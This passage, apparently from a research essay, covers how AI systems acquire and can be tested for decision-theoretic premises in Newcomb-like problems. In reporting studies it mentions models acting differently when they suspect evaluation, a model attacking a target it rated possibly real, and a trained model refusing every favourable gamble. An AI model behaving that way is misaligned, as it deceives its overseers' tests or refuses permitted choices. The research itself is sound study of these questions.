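Suppose a system plays Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate. If it averages its actual winnings, it learns to take one box. If it also looks in the opaque box after each round and works out what the other choice would have paid, it learns to take both, because taking both would always have paid $1,000 more. The alternative outcomes can be imaginary, so a system that practises on simulated experience could also learn to take both. In the smoking lesion problem, a system that learned only from real outcomes would avoid smoking, and one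 that also considered the alternatives would smoke.

Casper argues for this but reports no experiment, and Bell and colleagues' theorem shows that it does not hold in general. Their learner uses only rewards it actually received, yet it cannot settle on one-boxing when the predictor forecasts its policy. While the policy stays the same, the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the learner happens to take, so its records contain no correlation favouring one-boxing. Eells's tickle defence removes the correlation in a similar way, by supposing that the agent already knows the desires that led to the prediction.

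Casper also argues that learners that judge an action only by present and future rewards will be *updateful*, meaning they abandon earlier plans when their situation changes. He suggests that crediting each choice with the rewards from the whole episode, including those received before the choice, would teach a form of updateless behaviour. This does not seem sufficient in the transparent-box problem, because all the money arrives after the choice and there are no earlier rewards to add. An agent that sees the million still earns $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

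Ortega and colleagues (2021) give the closest demonstration of Casper's main point in *Shaking the foundations*. They show that a *sequence model*, which predicts the next item in a series as a language model predicts the next word, can mistake its own actions for evidence about its task. Suppose experts usually know which of two boxes contains a prize, and open that box 90 per cent of the time. A model trained on records of their choices has no information about where the prize is and picks the left box at random. If it treats its own choice like an expert's, it now gives the left box a 90 per cent chance of containing the prize, when it should still give it 50 per cent.

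*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains the error using Bayes' rule. Let θ be the location of the prize and a the action. A model that treats its action as an observation multiplies its credence in each location by P(a | θ), the probability that an expert would have taken that action if the prize were there. A model that treats its action as an intervention omits this factor, because its own choice did not depend on θ.

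Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a model to treat observations as evidence and its own actions as interventions, by using factual teaching signals for the observations and counterfactual ones for the actions. This supports Casper's idea that the form of the feedback matters, but it does not show that a system trained this way would follow CDT when it faced a predictor. Ortega and colleagues add that the error of treating actions as evidence disappears if no hidden factor influenced both the actions and the observations in the training data, and that the error may not matter much in many practical applications.

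### Whose decision theory governs the system

The reward may come from an overseer, who can be a person or a program. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that chooses the action it expects its overseer to score highest. The overseer scores an action by estimating how well it served the designers' goals. The overseer can use either EDT or CDT to make that estimate, and the agent can use either to predict its score.

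Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with the standard sums and a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent has won, the score depends only on that amount, so it doesn't matter how the overseer would have estimated it. The agent's own decision theory therefore determines its choice. A causal agent takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one.

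Now suppose that someone secretly invests the winnings, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. The agent's score then depends on the overseer's decision theory. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty scores them at $500,000 and $501,000. Because the agent's action directly causes its score, both evidential and causal agents take one box for the evidential overseer and both boxes for the causal one.

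A causal overseer agrees that an agent that took one box probably won more money, so the evidential score estimates its winnings more accurately. But if she uses that score, she trains the agent to make what she considers the wrong choice.

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer to settle such questions should have it score each action before it sees the results. These scores will be less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer looks at both the action and its results, the designers need to make sure that the overseer and the agent both use the intended theory.

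He considers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and leaves open which theory real learning algorithms follow. Bell and colleagues partly answer this question for value-based learners. If the score depends only on the action, such a learner faces an ordinary decision process and can learn to take one box for an evidential overseer. People who grade a chatbot's advice without finding out what happened to those who followed it are in a similar position to the second overseer, so their views about rational choice could shape what the chatbot recommends.

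### Premises in language models

A language model can acquire premises from the text it learns to predict, as in the example of the experts and the prize, and from the instructions in its prompt. Developers can also train it to reason in a particular way. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that further training on worked decisions made models apply their probabilities and the stated utilities more consistently. In many cases, the improvement carried over to subjects and wordings not in the training data. If a model learns a general procedure that contains a false premise, it will apply that premise more widely too.

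Another method is *character training*, in which developers describe the kind of agent they want and train the model to behave like it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to give models a particular attitude to risk. The hope is that a risk-averse AI system with bad goals would accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than gamble for more. The chosen utility function is u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is the change in the system's own wealth in dollars. An agent with this function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it prefers a sure $40 to that gamble. It still prefers a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a sure $5.

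Dhoot and colleagues wrote 12 versions of a "constitution", a list of first-person statements that included this formula. They put each one in a model's prompt, then trained a copy of the model to respond the same way to 960 everyday decisions without the prompt. None of these decisions had the format of the main test, in which the model chooses from a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the formula under the constitution that worked best for each model. The last column averages the results for four new formats, such as choosing through a software command or dividing up a budget.

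| Model | Menu: before training | Menu: constitution in prompt | Menu: after training | New formats: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 87 | 86 | 77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 88 | 91 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 85 | 54 | 90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 86 | 39 | 95 |

The Qwen models changed much less than the Gemma models on the menus but did better in the new formats. This may be because models were told to think briefly and give only the label of their choice on the menu test, but could write out a calculation in the new formats. On the budget task, the trained Qwen models typically wrote thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) before answering.

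Gemma-4-31B seems to have learned a cruder rule. It scored 100 per cent in three of the new formats, but on the budget task it put nothing into any of the 64 gambles. In a separate test of 64 gambles that the formula recommends accepting, it refused every one. It had accepted them all before training, and also when its prompt contained the constitution, which included the statement "I am risk-averse, not timid". A developer who tested only cases in which caution was correct would have missed the problem.

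The attitude also transferred unevenly across resources. Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 23 to 81 per cent on choices about computing time, but only from 21 to 26 per cent on choices about a user's money, and it stayed at 15 per cent on choices about saving lives. This may not be a failure, because the constitution required caution only with the model's own resources.

The formula limits how good an outcome can be but not how bad, so even a model that learned it perfectly would have a weakness. Such a model would pay more than $2,200 to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $5,000, so a stranger could exploit it with a barely credible threat. This also conflicts with another rule in the constitution, that the model should never give up a plainly good bet just to remove a tiny chance of loss.

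Some side effects of the training had little to do with risk. All four models became more willing to choose an immediate reward over a larger later one. On Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 33 per cent to between 68 and 78 per cent. It also rose to 53 per cent when Dhoot and colleagues trained the model to act like the keeper of a small-town mineral collection, which suggests that character training itself caused part of the change. But on Gemma-4-31B, the rate rose only with the risk-averse constitutions.

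Agreement with EDT on Newcomb-like questions also fell somewhat on all four models. Dhoot and colleagues think that a small shift towards causal reasoning suits a risk-averse agent. On Qwen3.8-27B, however, agreement fell from 74 to about 65 per cent with the risk-averse constitutions and to 66 per cent with the mineral collector, so the attitude to risk probably had little to do with the drop. On Qwen3.5-9B, agreement with EDT fell from 63 to about 53 per cent, but the model's preference for one-boxing on a separate set of questions rose from 48 to about 60 per cent. EDT usually recommends one-boxing, so the two tests suggest opposite changes in the model's decision theory.

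## Testing a system for a built-in assumption

Qwen3.5-9B's conflicting results suggest that counting a model's answers to a mixed list of questions may reveal little about the premises behind them. A tester can learn more by telling the same story many times and changing only the numbers. If a system's choice depends on the predictor's accuracy, the choice should change at a level of accuracy that the tester can calculate beforehand.

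### Varying the accuracy and the payoffs

Suppose the tester describes Newcomb's problem with $500,000 in the transparent box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The tester tries five levels of accuracy and asks about 20 times at each, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. The tester starts a new conversation for each question and alternates the order of the options. An evidential reasoner whose utility is proportional to money should switch from two boxes to one when the accuracy passes 75 per cent.

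| Stated accuracy | Expected payoff, one box | Expected payoff, both boxes | Switching system | One-boxing system | Two-boxing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | both | one | both |
| 60% | $600,000 | $900,000 | both | one | both |
| 70% | $700,000 | $800,000 | both | one | both |
| 80% | $800,000 | $700,000 | one | one | both |
| 90% | $900,000 | $600,000 | one | one | both |

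The switching system does not have a fixed accuracy built in, and it does not follow ordinary CDT, under which the accuracy makes no difference. It does not necessarily follow EDT, because an FDT agent would make the same five choices. It might not be calculating at all, since a system that takes one box whenever the predictor is described as at least 80 per cent accurate would also make those choices. To check, the tester can change the sum in the transparent box. With $300,000 in the box, the threshold falls to 65 per cent, so a system that calculates should take one box at 70 per cent. With $700,000, the threshold rises to 85 per cent, so it should take both boxes at 80 per cent.

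The one-boxing system may be assuming that predictors are always right. Or it may be ignoring the numbers because it learned from its training text that clever people take one box. The tester can separate these explanations by holding the stated accuracy at 60 per cent and raising the sum in the transparent box. An evidential reasoner who believes the 60 per cent figure will switch to taking both boxes at $200,000, one who assumes 90 per cent at $800,000, and one who assumes perfection at $1,000,000. The sum at which the system switches indicates the accuracy it is acting on. If it still takes only the opaque box when the transparent one holds $1,100,000, no belief about the predictor can explain its choice.

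The two-boxing system behaves as CDT recommends, but it could instead be an evidential reasoner that doubts the stated accuracy, or one that knows itself so well that its choice tells it nothing about the forecast, as in Eells's tickle defence. Putting only $1,000 in the transparent box helps rule out the first possibility, because an evidential reasoner would then take both boxes only if it thought the predictor was barely better than chance.

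A more useful test changes the story so that nobody predicts anything. An assistant watches which boxes the agent points to, misreads the choice with a stated probability, and only then fills the opaque box. The choice now affects the box's contents, so causal and evidential reasoners agree that the agent should switch from two boxes to one at 75 per cent accuracy. If the two-boxing system switches in this version, it can do the arithmetic and accepts stated accuracies, and it probably took both boxes earlier because it regarded their contents as settled. If it still takes both, the cause is something other than its decision theory.

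*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and Li, 2025) uses a comparable control in its "litmus tests", which measure how language models trade off conflicting objectives in economic decisions. Each test also scores how coherent the model's choices are (reliability) and how well it does the same task when given a single clear objective (competency). Without the competency score, a tester could mistake a model's inability to do the task for a preference.

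An agent's attitude to money can also move the threshold. If its utility is the square root of its winnings, an evidential reasoner with $500,000 in the transparent box switches to taking only the opaque box at about 81 per cent instead of 75. At 80 per cent it still takes both boxes, but it might do the same if its utility were proportional to money and it thought the tester had exaggerated the predictor's accuracy. The tester can avoid this confusion by paying in lottery tickets. If the transparent box holds 500 tickets out of 10,000 for a single prize, and the opaque box holds 1,000 or none, every ticket adds the same chance of winning. An evidential reasoner that maximises expected utility should then switch at 75 per cent, whatever its attitude to money.

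### Asking for the probabilities first

The tester has been assuming that the system believes the story's description of the predictor. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* uses a method that doesn't require this assumption. The method first gives a model evidence about an event, without any actions or payoffs, then asks for the event's probability and averages five answers. In a new conversation, it presents the same evidence with a decision to make and asks for both a probability and a choice. Only the payoffs and the description of the decision vary.

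In one case, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses. The model has to estimate the chance that the student will drop out and decide whether to provide academic support. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the model should intervene when its estimate exceeds 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9 per cent. If the costs are reversed, the threshold is about 91 per cent. The estimate should be the same with either set of costs, since the student has not changed.

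This design separates two faults that look alike from outside. A model may change its belief when the stakes change, or it may keep the belief and choose an action that doesn't follow from it. The experiment used 200 cases from 20 subjects, five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the decision, such as a bet or an insurance policy. Each combination was run twice, giving 16,000 decisions for each model and prompt style.

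Six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families had both faults. When they gave only a probability and an action, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their stated probability. Introducing the payoffs also shifted their estimates by about 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. For three of the larger models, reasoning in writing reduced the contradictions to 5–8 per cent.

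Further training reduced both faults, but unevenly. The models that learned to give short answers applied the costs well to new subjects, but when a decision was described in a way not used in training, they still contradicted their own estimates in 16 to 43 per cent of cases. Testing only familiar kinds of description would have made the training look more successful than it was.

In Newcomb's problem, the tester needs to know how likely the model thinks it is that the opaque box is full if it takes one box, and how likely if it takes both. Suppose the story says the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, but the model suspects a trick and answers 70 and 30 per cent. If the opaque box holds $1,000,000 when full and the transparent box holds $500,000, one-boxing is then worth $700,000 and two-boxing $800,000, so an evidential reasoner takes both. A tester who relied on the story's 90 per cent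 would see the model take both boxes and classify it as a causal reasoner.

The probabilities a model states may not be the ones it acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests this on medical diagnosis. If a model's stated probability captures everything that matters to its decision, other information about the case should not help to predict what it does. The stated probabilities often failed this test, although the models were usually more willing to act when they reported a higher risk. The failures were small for the strongest models. Asking a model for probabilities is therefore worthwhile if the tester also checks whether they predict its choices.

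Leaving a number out is another way to find an assumption. In a second experiment, *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Before training, models that gave short answers correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11 to 43 per cent of cases. After training on this task, the figure was 85 per cent for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93 per cent for the others.

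A tester could also leave out the predictor's accuracy. If the system detects the omission, its reply will contain a request for the figure or state the assumption used. If the system chooses without doing either, the tester can raise the visible sum to find out what accuracy it has assumed.

### How language models respond to a similar opponent

The experiment closest to this kind of test uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but they both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. A player who is likely to make the same choice as the other resembles Newcomb's predictor. An evidential reasoner facing such a player may cooperate, whereas a causal reasoner defects because its choice does not affect the other player's.

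In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 points, and asked each model ten times at every level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models behaved like the switching system. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched suddenly, while Gemini and Grok mixed cooperation and defection over several similarity levels.

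GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. In its written reasoning, it tended to treat the opponent as a separate decision-maker over whom it had no control, even at 100 per cent. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. With ten answers at each level, a 70 per cent rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, and none of the standard decision theories would explain it either.

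It is harder to say where a model *ought* to switch, because "70 per cent similar" does not specify what happens the rest of the time. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Let X be the probability that the opponent's similarity leads it to make the same choice.

- **If a dissimilar opponent always defects:** cooperating is worth 3X and defecting is worth 1, so an evidential reasoner cooperates when X is above 33 per cent.
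- **If a dissimilar opponent does the opposite:** cooperating is worth 3X and defecting is worth X + 5(1 − X), so an evidential reasoner cooperates only when X is above 71 per cent.

Kundu and colleagues found both readings in the models' written reasoning, though the first was much more common. Their formal model uses a similar idea. An agent considering a new strategy assumes that each opponent will make the same change with a probability equal to their similarity, and will otherwise keep its current strategy. At zero similarity, this gives the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. At full similarity, identical agents must choose whichever shared strategy is best for all of them.

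The models' choices changed with the payoffs much as the formal model predicts, and more so when the models reasoned for longer. This suggests that they were comparing payoffs and not just being kind to similar agents. Their written reasoning also supports this. Another language model searched it for 17 possible justifications and found that self-interest was important in every setting, while concern for both players' welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases.

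Other results suggest that some models rely on the similarity score even when it is uninformative. Scores based on answers about moral dilemmas, scientific knowledge or personality had nearly the same effect, although agreement about science seems weak evidence that two players will make the same choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that represented only random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. A model can therefore switch to cooperation at a reasonable level of similarity and still be easy to exploit with a false score.

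Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Scores of 80 per cent similar and 20 per cent different convey the same information, so a model that treats them differently is responding partly to the wording.

When the models read an opponent's reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves, they systematically rated it as high. This made cooperation more consistent, but assuming high similarity could also lower a model's payoff. Suppose a model always treats its opponent as nearly identical, when the true value of X is 20 per cent and dissimilar opponents defect. With the payoffs above, it would average 0.6 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

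Whether GPT 5.4 mini has a philosophical bug is debatable. Two copies of it would each get 1 when they could each have gotten 3. But Neal argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to an "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem than to the original, and that CDT gives the right decision there. On Neal's view, the six models that switched are the ones making a mistake.

### Questions about right answers and questions about attitudes

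Casper tested GPT-4 on decision problems in 2023, and in 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Their set separates questions of *capability*, which have an answer that all sides accept, from questions of *attitude*, on which decision theorists disagree. A capability question might ask what evidential decision theory recommends in a given case, and an attitude question might ask what the agent should do. The distinction matters because a model that cannot work out what a theory recommends may seem to reject it.

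According to Kundu and colleagues, Oesterheld and colleagues were the first to find that more capable models favour EDT more, and Anthropic found the same in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. More capable models may favour EDT because they reason better, because they have learned more from what people write about decision theory, or because developers train them differently. The correlation does not show which, so it does not establish that EDT is correct.

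A score for agreement with EDT also combines several kinds of answer. Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the EDT answer. Cooper judged that EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer on 13 of the questions. On two, ordinary EDT differs from both updateless EDT and FDT, so a model could lose marks for preferring a plan made in advance. One question was unclear, and one mentioned EDT by name in a way that made EDT and FDT give different answers.

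One of the 13 has the structure of the smoking lesion. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend the equivalent of smoking. A simple evidential reasoner also refuses to smoke, so the model may have scored lower on EDT because it gave too much weight to a correlation.

Cooper set aside another 16 answers because a model could give them for reasons unrelated to its own decision theory. In an example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Alice has written a machine-learning program and asks her AI assistant whether it has any concerns. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent whose behavior fits CDT better than EDT. When asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a model that preferred EDT might also say no, for example because it thought that Alice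 was entitled to choose either theory or that the difference would never matter to her.

Varying the predictor's accuracy is less open to this problem because the system has to make a choice rather than give an opinion about a theory. The two methods are best used together. If a system endorses EDT but takes both boxes at every accuracy, it either does not follow the theory it endorses or does not accept the story's description of the predictor.

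A direct question can get different answers in different settings. The blogger thezvi reported in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Claude treated FDT as obviously correct. Readers replied that when they asked in other contexts, Claude said it was not obvious which theory was right. He concluded that his question had probably biased the answer, because Claude had access to his identity and to memories of earlier conversations. He still thinks Claude follows FDT in practice because, he says, it correctly answers questions where FDT is right and CDT or EDT is wrong. Someone who rejects FDT could treat those answers as evidence of how Claude chooses without agreeing that they are correct.

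### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Suppose a system is told that the predictor is 60 per cent accurate. It takes one box when the transparent box holds $400,000 and both when it holds $600,000. If it is an evidential reasoner and its utility is proportional to money, it is acting as though the accuracy were between 70 and 80 per cent. The tester can then predict that it will take one box for any sum below $400,000 and both for any sum above $600,000, but cannot predict its choice for sums in between, such as $500,000. More tests would narrow the range, but every prediction assumes that the system reasons evidentially and that its utility is proportional to money.

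The range also applies only to this kind of problem. A system might overrate predictors in stories about boxes but judge them correctly in stories about insurance. Two systems can agree on every version of Newcomb's problem and disagree elsewhere, so the tester needs several kinds of problem. The table shows what four procedures would do when the transparent box holds $500,000, and when the homeowner's blackmail letter comes from a predictor who is 90 per cent accurate. The evidential reasoners in the table have no special knowledge of their own leanings.

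| Procedure | Newcomb's problem | Assistant fills the box after the choice | Blackmail letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes at every accuracy | switches at 75% | refuses |
| EDT | switches at 75% | switches at 75% | pays |
| FDT | switches at 75% | switches at 75% | refuses |
| EDT, certain that predictors are perfect | one box at every accuracy | switches at 75% | pays |

No two rows are the same, so these problems are enough to tell the four procedures apart, but not to distinguish every procedure a system might have. For example, a procedure that refused all demands for money, without considering any predictor, would turn down the letter just as FDT does.

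### When the system knows it is a test

Newcomb's problem is so well known that a language model may recognize it as a test. The model might then give the answer it expects the tester to approve of, and choose differently when real money is involved.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how strongly a model's beliefs about whether it is being evaluated can affect its behaviour. It uses a model whose output includes a marker that is sensitive to signs of evaluation. Adding a line describing the situation as an evaluation to the model's instructions made the marker more frequent. A line stating that it was not an evaluation brought the frequency close to zero on every set of questions. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because deployed models can also be tested.

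Recent commercial models often seem to notice tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript on whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 for Opus 5.5 and 32 for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often this happens but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour.

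A tester can estimate how much a system's awareness of being tested affects its answers to Newcomb-like problems by running the whole series twice, once telling the system that it is being evaluated and once telling it that it is not. If the system switches its choice at 75 per cent both times, that awareness probably has little effect on this choice. The tester can also disguise the problem, for example as a supplier that fills an order according to its forecast of what the customer will buy. But the new wording can also affect the answer, so it is best to use several disguises.

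### Making the predictor real

A system has nothing at stake when it only states a choice. Mythos 5 kept attacking a target that it said had a 5 per cent chance of being real, and a model's description of what it would do in Newcomb's problem may also be a poor guide to its actions. A tester can instead run the problem with a real predictor of the kind that Neal describes, and give the system what it wins.

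When the system is software, the tester can set the predictor's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* mentions that the program used to run its models returns identical text whenever the prompt and the random seed (the number that determines the program's "random" choices) are the same. A tester could therefore run a system once, record its choice, and reverse the record 20 per cent of the time. The tester would then fill the box according to the record and run the system again with the same prompt and seed. The prediction would be 80 per cent accurate whichever choice the system makes. The boxes could contain something the system needs for its task, such as computing time.

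The forecasting run and the run in which the system makes its choice have to use the same seed. Suppose a system takes one box in 80 per cent of runs, and the tester forecasts each choice from a run with a different seed. The forecast will be one-boxing 80 per cent of the time, whichever choice the system makes. It therefore carries no information about that choice, and even an evidential reasoner that knew this should take both boxes.

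Telling the system how the predictor works can also prevent the test from distinguishing causal from evidential reasoners. Like the person in Neal's argument about simulations, the system cannot tell whether it is in the first run, which determines what goes in the box, or the second, which collects the money. Suppose it thinks each is equally likely and cares about the money in both cases. If it is in the first run, taking one box raises the chance of a full box from 20 to 80 per cent, which is worth $600,000. If it is in the second, taking one box loses the $500,000 in the transparent box. On average, one-boxing gains $300,000 and loses $250,000, so even a causal reasoner should take one box. It would switch to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy reached 75 per cent, exactly as an evidential reasoner does.

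### Steering a model towards one box

Researchers can also intervene inside a model with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the network's internal activity to make some behaviour more likely. To build one for one-boxing, they give the model many questions based on Newcomb's problem, each once with the one-boxing answer and once with the two-boxing answer. They record the internal activity each time and average the differences between the two versions. If the model represented "take one box" as a single direction in its activity, adding this average would push it towards one-boxing.

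In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tried to steer 36 behaviours, including "one-box tendency", in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model released in 2023. He built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. On average across the 36 behaviours, the vectors worked in the intended direction, but they made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That proportion ranged from 3 to 50 per cent, depending on the behaviour.

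Steering worked better when the differences between the paired answers pointed in roughly the same direction. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training questions, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was consistently best. He concludes that adding one fixed vector cannot capture how the model represents some behaviours. Failing to steer a model towards taking one box would therefore not show that it lacks a built-in assumption about predictors.

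Successful steering can also be misleading. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of steering often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B. So a vector meant to encourage one-boxing might partly encourage the model to answer "A". *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), whose eight tasks include one-box tendency, recommends judging steering methods by whether they keep working when the input changes rather than by their results on clean prompts.

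A tester could check a steered model by varying the predictor's accuracy again. If steering raised the model's estimate of the predictor's accuracy, the model should still take both boxes when the visible sum is larger than anything the opaque box could hold. If it takes only the opaque box even then, steering has changed its answer without giving it a belief that would justify the new answer.

Braun's instructions for some of his training questions do not separate these possibilities. He encouraged one-boxing by asking the model to answer as someone who trusts predictive systems and wants the best long-term outcome, and two-boxing by asking it to answer as someone who is sceptical of such systems and prefers an immediate, guaranteed reward. Neither description fits a causal decision theorist who is certain that the predictor is right but takes both boxes because the money is already in place.

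## Dividing confidence among decision theories

A system's designer could let it divide its credence between causal and evidential decision theory and take both into account when it chooses. The designer would then not have to hard-code an answer to a question on which philosophers are split 39 per cent to 31.

An agent facing Newcomb's problem can be uncertain about a fact, such as the predictor's accuracy, or about which decision theory it should use. Suppose it thinks the predictor's accuracy is equally likely to be 99 or 60 per cent. It can use the average, 79.5 per cent, in an evidential calculation, and after watching a few dozen predictions it will have a good idea which figure is correct. But watching more predictions won't show it whether a correlation it cannot influence should affect its choice. It has to base its credences in decision theories mainly on arguments, and the designer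 has to decide which arguments should count and how much.

### Weighting each theory's valuation

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, explores the idea that an agent should choose in the light of its uncertainty about decision theory. An earlier version of the work, in MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), gives a rule for doing so. The agent takes the value that each theory assigns to an act, multiplies it by its credence in that theory, and adds the results:

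MEV(A) = C(D₁) × V₁(A) + C(D₂) × V₂(A) + …

Here C(D₁) is the agent's credence in the first decision theory and V₁(A) is the value of act A according to that theory. MacAskill calls the total the act's "meta expected value".

Take Newcomb's problem with the standard sums and a perfect predictor. EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, a difference of $999,000. CDT values two-boxing $1,000 more highly than one-boxing, whatever the agent believes about the opaque box. If e is the agent's credence in EDT and the rest goes to CDT, it should take one box when:

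e × $999,000 > (1 − e) × $1,000

This holds whenever e is above 0.001. An agent that is 99.8 per cent confident in CDT should therefore still take one box.

MacAskill supports the idea with two cases. In the first, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds the means to save a million lives if the predictor forecast one-boxing. In the second, the transparent box holds the means to save a million lives, and the opaque box holds the gum and the means to save a million more if the predictor forecast one-boxing. EDT recommends taking one box in both cases, and CDT recommends taking two. MacAskill thinks it would clearly be wrong to take the gum in the first case, and just as wrong to leave the transparent box in the second. In each case, he sides with the theory on which a million lives are at stake over the theory on which only the gum is. Someone who faced both problems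 at once and followed these judgements would choose a combination that neither theory recommends.

*The Evidentialist’s Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, offers further arguments. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident in EDT, the transparent box holds $980,000, and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. Under EDT, both choices have an expected value of $990,000, while under CDT, taking both boxes is better by $980,000. It therefore seems that the agent should take both, but EDT alone cannot explain why.

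They also imagine a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct. Someone about to make a choice on which lives depend would surely pay $5 to read it. Yet both CDT and EDT imply that the $5 is wasted, because CDT already recommends two-boxing and EDT already recommends one-boxing. Only a standard that accounts for the agent's doubt about which theory is correct can justify the purchase.

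The rule also suggests that one-boxers may be less committed to EDT than they think. MacAskill, who once considered himself a "stark-raving one-boxer", proposes a version with $10 in the transparent box and $20 or nothing in the opaque one, so that each theory favours its own choice by $10. He feels almost no inclination to take only the opaque box until it might hold 20 times as much as the transparent one. Under the credence-weighting rule, someone who switches at that point is acting on a credence in EDT of about 5 per cent.

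### When large stakes decide

The calculation extends to imperfect predictors. With K in the transparent box, M possibly in the opaque one, and a predictor of accuracy q, the agent should take one box when:

e × (2q − 1) > K/M

If e is 1, this is the ordinary evidential condition. A lower credence in EDT reduces the weight of the correlation between the choice and the forecast. The table gives the credence in EDT above which the agent should take one box when M is $1,000,000.

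| Predictor accuracy | $1,000 visible | $100,000 visible | $500,000 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.125% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 0.25% | 25% | never |
| 51% | 5% | never | never |

CDT's preference for two-boxing does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, so a mistake about accuracy affects only EDT's contribution to the weighted comparison. Suppose an agent with 20 per cent credence in EDT and 80 per cent in CDT finds $100,000 in the transparent box and assumes that the predictor is perfect. The weighted case for one-boxing is 0.2 × $900,000 = $180,000, against 0.8 × $100,000 = $80,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. If the predictor is in fact right 70 per cent of the time, EDT favours one-boxing by only $300,000. The weighted figure falls to $60,000, and the agent should have taken both boxes. Its false belief about accuracy changed its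 choice even though it had most of its credence in CDT.

A stranger can change the agent's choice by naming a bigger prize. If he convinces the agent that he is a perfect predictor and that the opaque box may hold $1 billion, the agent will give up the $1,000 in the other box even if its credence in evidential decision theory (EDT) is just over one in a million.

Dividing its credence also fails to protect an agent from the schemes that exploit each theory. When the letter about termites arrives from an infallible predictor, paying is $999,000 better than refusing under EDT and $1,000 worse under CDT, so the agent pays unless its credence in EDT is below 0.1 per cent. When the seller offers the two boxes, at least one is worth $0.50 or more above its price under CDT, while either is worth $0.25 less than its price under EDT, so the agent buys unless its credence in EDT is at least two thirds.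 No division of credence between the two theories avoids both losses, and an agent that splits its credence evenly loses money to both schemes, whereas a pure causal or evidential reasoner loses to only one. Giving a third of its credence to FDT, which refuses the letter, would help little, because under FDT a policy of paying costs only $990 on average, far less than the $999,000 advantage of paying under EDT.

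The rule also makes a system harder to test. An agent that is certain of EDT and thinks the predictor is 60 per cent accurate will switch to two-boxing when the visible sum passes $200,000, and so will an agent that has a 20 per cent credence in EDT and thinks the predictor is perfect. The tester can tell them apart with the story in which an assistant fills the box after the choice, because both theories then take accuracy into account. There, the first agent still switches at $200,000, but the second does not switch until $1,000,000.

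### The Evidentialist's Wager

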